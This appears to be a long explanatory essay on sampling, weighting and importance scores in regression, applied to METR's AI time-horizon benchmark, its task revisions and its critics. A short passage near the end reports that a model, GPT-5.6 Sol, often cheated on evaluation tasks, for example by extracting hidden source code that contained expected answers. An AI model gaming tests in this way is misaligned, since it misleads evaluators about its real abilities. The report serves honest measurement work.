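An evaluator would make the same mistake if she took a chatbot's failures from user complaints and its successes from a random sample of the log. Programmers may complain more often than other users, because their code visibly fails to run. Programming questions would then appear to cause failures in the regression, even if the chatbot answers them correctly as often as other questions. She should draw both groups from the same log and let the chance of selecting an answer depend only on whether it was right.

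### When the regression has the wrong form

Logistic slopes are no longer protected from changes in the sample when the logistic model is wrong. *More Efficient Estimation for Logistic Regression with Optimal Subsample* (2018) explains that there is then no true coefficient to recover. The estimates usually converge to the weights that minimise the expected loss, and those weights depend on the mix of cases.

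Suppose a third of a model's prompts are short, a third medium and a third long, coded 0, 1 and 2. The model handles 95% of the short and medium prompts correctly but only 50% of the long ones. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log-odds, so it can't describe a drop that happens entirely between medium and long prompts. The slope is −1.93 when the regression is fitted to all the prompts. If the analyst keeps every failure but only one in twenty of the successes, the slope is −1.51, and adjusting the intercept doesn't correct it.

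Inverse-probability weighting brings the slope back to about −1.93 in a large sample. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) instead proposes fitting a rough pilot model, then preferentially keeping the cases whose outcomes are surprising given their features, such as a failure on an easy question. If the pilot is consistent, the final estimate converges to the same weights as a fit to the full population, even when the logistic model is wrong. If the logistic model is also right and the pilot is independent of the data, the estimate's variance is exactly twice that of a fit to the full data, which may be acceptable when the full data set is very large.

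Even if an analyst recovers the slope of −1.93, it doesn't describe the prompts well. If she fitted a separate accuracy for each length, she would learn that accuracy drops only on long prompts, which she can't learn from either slope.

### Whether to weight the regression

Economists have long disagreed about whether to use sampling weights in a regression. In *What Are We Weighting For?*, Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013) argue that the choice depends on the purpose.

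Weighting is uncontroversial when the aim is to describe a population. One example is an American household survey that began in 1968 and deliberately included extra low-income families. Its estimate of the 1967 poverty rate is 26% without weights and 12% with them, close to the official 13%. In a regression of log earnings on race, education and experience, weighting also changes the coefficient for black men from −0.344 to −0.260, which reduces their estimated earnings shortfall compared with similar white men from 29% to 23%.

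The case for weighting is weaker when the aim is to estimate a causal effect and the regression has the right form. If sampling depends only on the features, the weighted and unweighted estimates are both consistent, and weights may just add noise. Solon and colleagues show how much precision weights can lose, using a regression of American divorce rates on changes in divorce law. Earlier researchers had weighted each state by its population to make the estimates more precise. Without those weights, the standard errors for effects over the first eight years were about half as large. The weights were meant to correct for unequal error variances rather than unequal sampling, but any weights that vary a lot can reduce precision in this way.

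In the exam bank, weighting the equally allocated sample moves the expected slope from −0.425 back to −0.40, the slope of the best straight line for the whole bank, but raises the standard error from 0.023 to 0.029. The weights are still worth using here if the analyst wants the bank's slope, because they reduce the typical total error from about 0.034 to 0.029.

Solon and colleagues suggest reporting both versions, with standard errors that stay valid when some groups are noisier than others. If the two versions clearly differ, either the sampling depends on the outcome or the regression leaves something out. But a small sample may not reveal the problem. With 200 exam questions, the expected gap between the two is 0.025, only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.021, so the comparison would often miss the bend in the line.

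#### A test with a known answer

In *Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling to Eliminate Sample Induced Bias*, Nahorniak, Larsen and colleagues (2015) measured what happens when ecologists ignore how they drew their samples. They simulated populations of 1,400 rows with one outcome and six features, then divided the rows into five strata by outcome value. Rows with the lowest outcomes had a 71% chance of selection, compared with 14% for those with the highest. The researchers drew thousands of samples, each of 400 or 500 rows (the article gives both sizes).

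The correction resamples the data, drawing rows with replacement, with probability inversely proportional to their original chance of selection. The analyst fits the regression to the new sample, repeats the process many times and averages the slopes. For a linear regression, ordinary weights would have much the same effect. Resampling is more useful for methods that don't accept weights, because it changes only the sample.

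| Feature | True slope | Selection ignored | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| X2 | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.112 |
| X3 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.437 |
| X4 | −0.120 | −0.110 | −0.120 |
| X5 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| X6 | −0.080 | −0.057 | −0.080 |

Ignoring the selection probabilities shifted the slopes by between 2% and 70%, although the 70% shift was for X5, whose true slope is almost zero. The largest slope hardly changed, but X4 fell from second place to fourth. Correcting the bias raised the standard errors by about half. The bias was about one standard error for X1 but nearly three for X6.

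The strata in this simulation depended on the outcome, which is the kind of sampling that harms a linear regression. The results are therefore weak evidence about samples stratified by features.

Nahorniak and colleagues also analysed real data on young steelhead trout from 350 stream sites in the American Northwest. The slopes for nine habitat features differed by 14% to 89% depending on whether the analysis corrected for how the sites were sampled. The slope for water conductivity, for example, was 0.13 without the correction and 0.23 with it. Nobody knows the true slopes, and the researchers assume the corrected ones are right. The smallest differences are well within the standard errors. Because the planners had defined the strata before the data were collected, some of the larger differences may come from curved relationships or missing features.

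### Importance scores for a finished model

Shuffling a feature's values and measuring the rise in a finished model's error gives the feature's permutation importance.

For a linear model with independent features, the score has a simple formula. Write e for the model's original error on an item, and β for the weight of feature x. Shuffling replaces x with x′, the value from another item, so the new error is e − β(x′ − x). If the original errors are uncorrelated with the feature, the mean squared error rises by β² times the average of (x′ − x)². Two independent draws of x differ by 2Var(x) in average squared terms, so

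permutation importance = 2β²Var(x).

Changing the test sample does not change a feature's weight, which is part of the model, but it can change the feature's variance and therefore its importance. Doubling the feature's standard deviation in the sample quadruples its importance.

Changing the test sample can reverse the ranking of features by importance. Suppose a model predicts how long a coding task will take, adding three minutes for every file to edit and two minutes for every page of instructions. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 in the test sample, their importance scores are 18 for files and 8 for instructions. If a colleague tests the same model on tasks where the standard deviation of instruction length is 2 pages, the score for instructions rises to 32, so instruction length seems almost twice as important as the number of files. If every task in a sample has instructions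 of the same length, the score for instructions is zero.

The same change in the sample can affect measures of importance differently. In the exam bank with equal steps in accuracy, moving from proportional to equal allocation raises the permutation importance of difficulty by 48%, from 0.144 to 0.213. R² rises by only 12%, because it is divided by the variance of the scores.

Inverse-probability weighting can recover the importance for the whole population, but the analyst must use the same weights both when she averages the errors and when she draws the replacement values x′. If she weights only the errors in the equally allocated sample, she gets 0.219, which is further from the correct 0.144 than the unweighted score.

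#### Correlated features

A sample can also change how features relate to each other. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that shuffling can produce inputs outside the range of the real data, such as a one-file task with the instructions for a fifty-file task. The model's prediction for such an input may be arbitrary, so the importance score partly reflects how the model extrapolates.

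One alternative is leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which measures how much worse the predictions get when a model is trained without the feature. This score depends strongly on the correlations between features. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. A linear model trained without the first feature will use the second as a substitute. On test data with the same correlation, the mean squared error rises by only 0.36β², where β is the first feature's weight in the full model. On a test sample balanced so that the two features are uncorrelated, the substitute no longer helps, and the error rises by 1.64β².

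The LOCO score is more than four times as high on the balanced sample, while permutation importance is 2β² on both. Both LOCO scores are valid, but they measure different things. The score on the first sample measures how much the feature adds in the population where the model was trained, and the score on the balanced sample measures how much would be lost without it if the usual relationship between the features broke down. If an analyst reports only "importance", readers can't tell which of these she measured.

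### How stable importance scores are

Even with a fixed design, importance scores vary from one sample to the next. Suppose an analyst shuffles a feature's values across 200 test items. The model then gets 20 items wrong that it got right before, and 8 right that it got wrong before, so its accuracy falls by 12/200, or 6 percentage points. Since the same items appear before and after, she can use the paired formula, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so she can't say that this feature matters more than one whose shuffling lowers accuracy by 4 points. Repeating the shuffle many times would average out the randomness of the shuffling but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty due to which items are in the sample.

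The model is another source of variation, since training it again on new data may produce different weights. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) separated variation due to the model from variation due to the sample for curves that show how predictions change with a feature. To draw the simplest of these, the partial dependence curve, the analyst sets the feature to one value for every item in the sample, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The researchers also tested accumulated local effects, which divide the feature's range into intervals, average the change in prediction across each interval using only the items in it, and add up the changes.

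One study simulated three settings in which the true relationship was known. It trained two kinds of model on either 1,250 or 10,000 data points, tuning some models well and deliberately overfitting others. It repeated each combination 30 times and computed the curves from the training data, from a validation set containing a fifth of the data, or by cross-validation.

The table shows results for one feature of an overfitted XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) trained in the setting with 1,250 points. The last column gives the share of the variance that came from the sample used to compute the curve, and the rest came from the model.

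| Curve | Computed on | Total variance | Share from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Training data | 0.086 | 3% |
| Partial dependence | Validation data | 0.112 | 13% |
| Accumulated local effects | Training data | 1.02 | 58% |
| Accumulated local effects | Validation data | 4.66 | 67% |

For partial dependence, nearly all the instability came from retraining the model, so a larger test sample would have helped little. Accumulated local effects were much more sensitive to the sample because each interval contained only a few items. The validation set had only 250 items. Heiß and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to compute both curves on the larger training set. They found no systematic bias from doing so for partial dependence, even with overfitted models. Their advice does not extend to permutation importance, which depends on the model's errors and can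 be misleading when computed on the training data.

Heiß and colleagues also prove that, once a partial dependence curve is centred, its sampling variance comes only from interactions between the feature and the others. In the model of coding tasks, which has no interactions, the curve rises by three minutes per file whichever tasks the analyst uses. The centred curve is therefore safer to compare across differently designed samples than an importance score. Their experiments used only samples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and they leave cases where the two distributions differ for future work.

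#### Averaging models or averaging scores

Analysts can deal with unstable models by training several and combining them. They can average the models' predictions and compute the importance scores once, or compute scores for each model and average those. Paillard and colleagues compared the two approaches using neural networks and random forests on three artificial data sets with 20 features. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds.

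Averaging the predictions first gave more accurate LOCO scores and separated relevant features from irrelevant ones more reliably. A single model has errors that make its scores too high or too low in a systematic way, and averaging many such scores leaves that bias in place. Averaging the predictions makes the model itself more accurate. Under the researchers' assumptions, the error in the LOCO score shrinks by a factor of

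ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

apart from sampling noise, where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would have a factor of 0.55.

The gain was barely visible for permutation importance. That method applies the same model before and after shuffling a feature's values, so much of the model's error cancels out.

Paillard and colleagues also used data on 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, to predict body mass index from proteins in the blood. An ensemble of ten models had an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for its members. Averaging the members' importance scores and scoring the ensemble directly both identified well-known proteins such as leptin, which regulates appetite. For two other proteins that earlier research had linked to insulin and fat, the error bars on the averaged scores largely overlapped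 zero, while the ensemble's scores were clearer.

These experiments varied the models and the amount of data but not the sample design. Combining models makes the importance scores less sensitive to random variation in training, but if a test sample has twice the usual spread of a feature, the combined model's score for that feature will be inflated too.

### Regressing test scores on item features

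Evaluators of language models increasingly regress test scores on item features to learn what makes a question hard. Scales++ chooses questions using 16 demand ratings, which could also serve as the features in such a regression. Everything above about fitted weights applies to these regressions, and benchmarks tend to violate the conditions that make the weights reliable.

The first problem is that a regression may leave out features that affect the score. Suppose a model gets 80% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions right, whatever their length, and that 20% of the algebra questions are long, compared with 80% of the geometry questions. If an analyst regresses scores on length alone, the slope will depend on the sample's mix of algebra and geometry.

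| Sample | Accuracy on short questions | Accuracy on long questions | Apparent effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half algebra, half geometry | 74% | 56% | −18 points |
| 90% algebra, 10% geometry | 79% | 71% | −8 points |
| Half and half, with length balanced within each subject | 65% | 65% | 0 |

Two benchmarks could therefore give different weights for length even though length has no effect on this model. Adding subject to the regression reduces the weight for length to zero in all three samples. In practice, an analyst can't be sure she has labelled every feature that matters, so she should expect some weights to change when she moves to another benchmark.

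Benchmark builders also often select on the outcome by discarding questions that existing models answer correctly. This resembles a case-control sample, but the ln 3 correction doesn't apply because the chance of keeping a question depends on an older model's answer and not directly on the newer model's. If the two models tend to fail on the same questions, the slopes for the newer model can be biased. Weighting can't correct this if the builders discarded every question the older model got right.

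Random errors in a feature's labels also distort its slope, pulling it towards zero by a factor of Var(x)/(Var(x) + Var(error)). Suppose the difficulty ratings in the bank with equal steps contain random errors with a variance of 0.25. The expected slope is then −0.26 in a proportional sample and −0.29 in a sample with equal numbers at each true difficulty, instead of −0.40 in both. So if the labels are noisy, sampling on a feature can change its slope even when the regression is correctly specified. This matters when a language model supplies the ratings, or when human labels match how hard the questions are for models as weakly as they did in NIST's study of GPQA-Diamond.

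#### An attempt to explain which tasks suit AI agents

A researcher used data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, to investigate why agents do better on some tasks than on others that take people equally long. METR's fitted curve predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a skilled person needs. For each task, the researcher averaged the gap between the actual success rate and this prediction over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

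GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 yes-or-no features. These included whether the agent could check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembled those in its training data, and whether it could succeed by combining known methods. The researcher had named three features in advance as the most promising. All three had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one was in the wrong direction. Of the other features, only the one about combining known methods had a significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant on one of three measures.

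These features may still matter. The tasks were nearly all software problems that a computer can grade automatically, so many of the features may have varied little, which would make their effects hard to measure. For a yes-or-no feature, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks that have it. This is 0.5 if half the tasks have the feature and 0.3 if 90% do. By the formula for the standard error of a slope, the 90% sample needs about 2.8 times as many tasks to measure the effect equally well.

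Testing many features makes the problem worse. With 25 features that have no effect, an analyst using the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false discovery. The researcher also computed wider intervals to allow for this, but those make real effects harder to detect. Errors in GPT-5.4's ratings, or in the estimates of how long people need, could also have hidden a real relationship.

A study designed to measure the effect of each feature would start with a few features and choose tasks so that about half have each one, with as little correlation between the features as possible. It would need far fewer tasks than a sample of ordinary work would, but its results would need to be weighted to estimate an agent's average success on ordinary work.

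## How far capability results depend on which tasks are tested

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of what AI agents can do, is based on a sample of about 230 tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. A five-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people.

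### How METR computes a horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. They take people between one second and about 30 hours. An agent typically attempts each task eight times.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR gives the regression it fits to each agent's results:

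chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is a fitted weight that controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the task length with an 80% chance is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The slope is easier to understand as the fall in the log-odds of success with each doubling of task length, which is β × ln 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite. An agent with that horizon would have an 80% horizon of 26 minutes if the slope were 0.4 per doubling, and 58 minutes if it were 0.6. The slope therefore matters as much as the 50% horizon to someone who needs reliable work. METR's figures for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, are about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%,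 which imply a slope of about 0.41.

A family can contain up to 20 tasks, and METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The design-effect formula implies that 16 tasks carry as much information as four independent ones if the correlation between their results is 0.2. The rule is therefore a reasonable compromise when nobody knows the correlation. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

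To get a confidence interval, METR resamples the task families, then the tasks within each chosen family, then the attempts at each task. It then recomputes the weights and refits the curve, and repeats the whole process many times. On the original suite, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or about 2 to 21 hours. One of the paper's main authors wrote on METR's website that they have no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

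More attempts at the same tasks would hardly reduce the error in the average score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each of the mixed tasks was 50%, then by Miller's formula, the choice of tasks would account for 94% of the variance in its average score over eight attempts per task.

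### What happened when METR changed the tasks

In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or the estimated time a human needs for 53 others, leaving 102 unchanged. It also moved to different test software. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had tested on the original suite. The table shows the 50% horizons, in minutes, for the seven of these models whose old and new estimates are listed side by side in the announcement.

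| Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. The horizon's doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. For the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested the earliest models and used their old estimates in both calculations.

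If the horizon doubles every 109 days, it grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

The new horizons generally fell inside the old confidence intervals, but METR points out that this is only limited reassurance, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites overlap heavily. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different difficulty distribution, which can happen when nobody has fixed a strict rule for choosing tasks. As with the new ImageNet test set, resampling tasks within one suite can't show how the results would change under a different selection rule.

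The enlarged suite made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, mainly because the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. However, METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated how long the others take. By May 2026, it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on this suite.

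### A handful of tasks worth almost five hours

Thirty-four of the 228 tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, even by accident. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on three of them where Opus 4.5 had scored 0%, 25% and 50%, and 86% on another where Opus 4.5 had scored 25%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR's explanation is that RE-Bench consists of optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at, and that a few tasks can change the result a lot. If so, the 12-hour figure depends on how many of the suite's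 longest tasks happen to be optimization problems, but isn't a result of cheating.

The shortest tasks also affect the estimated time horizons. Agents sometimes fail trivial tasks, and the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting them makes the curve flatter, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the implied slope rose from 0.41 to roughly 0.65 per doubling of task length.

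This is a practical case of a regression with the wrong form, whose weights depend on which items it is fitted to. METR tried about a dozen other curves. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. When METR held out one family of tasks at a time, a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted results most accurately, which suggests that the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each agent.

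The task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. As with noisy difficulty labels, these errors flatten the slope. The lengths of the longest tasks are also more likely to be overestimates, since a task can rank among the longest because someone misjudged it.

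To estimate how noise in the task lengths affects the horizons, METR added more noise, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. The method is rough, and METR warns readers not to rely on the exact results, but the corrections are large.

| Data used for Opus 4.6, with the logistic curve | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks, with perfect results under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
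| All tasks, corrected for noise in lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise in lengths | 5.3 hours |

METR mistakenly used a penalty that made its fitted curves too flat. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and most of its alternative analyses gave results inside the published intervals.

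### Horizons for other kinds of work

The intervals apply only to work like METR's tasks. When METR applied the same method to mathematics, the horizons were fairly similar. For visual computer use, where an agent has to interpret a screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 300 minutes on software tasks and 5 minutes on visual ones, with a slope of 0.4 per doubling on both. The length at which it succeeds half the time on a mixture of the two depends on the proportions:

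| Share of visual tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 300 minutes |
| 10% | 220 minutes |
| 50% | 39 minutes |
| All | 5 minutes |

The agent is the same in every row. A company that wants to know what agents could do for its staff has to decide which row's tasks resemble its own work, and a confidence interval for the top row doesn't help with that decision.

Task length may not predict success for some groups of tasks. The METR author mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer needs, and the author doesn't know why it doesn't correlate with success.

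High reliability is also hard to measure. The same author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%.

### The critics and METR's replies

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human completion times come from a small, biased group. METR's paper had already listed several ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, agents don't have to deal with other agents, they rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes.

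METR's staff largely accept the criticism of the tasks. They say that agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. The METR author adds that METR, like other benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. This selection could bias the results even when the tasks are meant to be equally fair to people and models.

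The criticism of the human timings is harder to assess, because some of the likely errors raise the horizons and others lower them. METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average, most of them from well-known universities. They had little context for each task, and METR thinks an expert who knew the project would usually be faster. Using that expert's times would lower the horizons. But METR also ignores people's failed attempts, even though someone giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that.

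ErnestScribbler (2026) measured some of these effects by reanalysing METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

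That supports METR's main defence, that the rate of growth matters more than any one model's horizon. If every horizon is too high by a factor of 2.3, models will reach any given length 1.2 doublings later than the chart suggests, or about three and a half months later at 89 days per doubling. The defence is weaker if the error grows with task length. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the long tasks have no human timings, so consistent errors in estimating how long they take people could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data.

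### Newer tasks and real work

METR has since changed the tasks again, and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

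The only newer horizon available is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but the two figures cover different models and different tasks.

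OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest much shorter horizons. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. A logistic curve through the October figures, with each group placed at the middle of its range, reaches 50% at just over two hours, or slightly more than a twentieth of a 40-hour week.

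The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The average success rate across all of OpenAI's research tasks would rise if researchers gave agents more monitoring tasks, even if the agents didn't improve.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as evidence that METR's chart is badly misleading. He argues that automatic grading favours tidy tasks and excludes the messiness of real work, and that the gap is widening. In support, he cites OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

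The level of OpenAI's figures is good evidence that METR's horizons don't carry over directly to everyday research. The trend is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's task lengths and success rates are estimates and its researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. METR's tasks are less realistic, but they stay mostly the same from one model to the next, which makes them better for measuring change. Testing later models on a random sample of OpenAI's tasks from one month would combine realistic tasks with a consistent test.

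### How often the order of models changes

METR's change of tasks moved individual time horizons by up to 57%, but the seven models it compared side by side stayed in the same order. This is a weak test of whether rankings depend on the tasks, because there were only seven models and many were far apart. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4, the closest pair on the enlarged suite, shrank from 57% on the original tasks (8.5 and 5.4 minutes) to almost nothing on the enlarged suite (3.6 and 3.5 minutes).

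For ordinary benchmarks, the paired formula gives the chance that a random set of questions will put the weaker of two models ahead. The figures below ignore ties and assume, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B, that the models score differently on 9% of the questions.

| True gap in accuracy | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37% | 23% | 15% |
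| 3 points | 16% | 1.2% | 0.07% |
| 5 points | 5% | 0.01% | almost 0 |

A leaderboard with many models one point apart will therefore have some of them in the wrong order, even with 1,000 questions. These probabilities assume that the questions are all drawn from the same population. If they are instead drawn from a subject that suits one of the models, the true gap changes too, and adding more questions will not restore the old order.

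#### Prompts, graders and test software

The evaluator's settings can also change the order. METR measured one such effect when it moved from Vivaria, its own test program, to Inspect. Three models attempted both suites on both programs, so the effect of changing the tasks can be compared directly with the effect of changing the software. The horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Original suite, Vivaria | Original suite, Inspect | Enlarged suite, Vivaria | Enlarged suite, Inspect |
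|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, adding the new tasks raised the time horizon by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect. Switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the original tasks and raised it by 3% on the enlarged suite. For GPT-4o, changing the tasks had about the same effect as changing the software. Neither change made much difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR concludes that the software accounts for a fairly small share of the changes between its two releases. The table is consistent with that, but three models are too few to estimate the share reliably.

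Some of the differences between programs are due to chance, because METR reran the agents each time. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 still scored significantly higher on Vivaria. METR suspects that these two models were sensitive to the scaffold, the part of the program that supplies a model's prompts and tools. Only three of the 170 tasks differed significantly between programs, no more than would be expected by chance.

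Scoring rules can have a larger effect than either. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. The evaluator decides whether to count such a run as a success, a failure or no result, and this choice affects a model that cheats often far more than one that rarely does. METR adds that the prompts may influence how often models cheat, so the effects of prompts and scoring are difficult to separate.

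Adding questions to a test reduces the error from the choice of questions, but not the error from settings such as the prompt. Suppose two models have a true gap of 3 points, and switching between reasonable prompts moves the gap up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a test of 500 questions with one randomly chosen prompt, the weaker model scores higher about 11% of the time, compared with 1.2% if the prompt had no effect. With 5,000 questions, the chance is still 7%. An evaluator with a large benchmark and one prompt would therefore do better to spend part of her budget on a second and third prompt. If she has only 100 questions, she should usually add more questions first.

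#### Which differences survive

In METR's data, models that are far apart stay in the same order when the tasks and software change. The horizon for o3 was at least ten times that of GPT-4o in all four combinations of tasks and software. With the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led o3 by 30% on Vivaria and 110% on Inspect, so the size of a lead is much less dependable than which model is ahead. The METR author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

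The finding of rapid growth also holds, since horizons double within months on both the original and the enlarged suite, and in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The exact pace is less certain. So is the newest model's horizon, usually the headline figure, because it is closest to the end of the suite, where METR has the fewest tasks and the least reliable human times. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) based its capability testing on just five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual arguments. Five difficult tasks can show a good deal about how a model handles each one, but they are far too few to estimate precisely its success on AI research in general.
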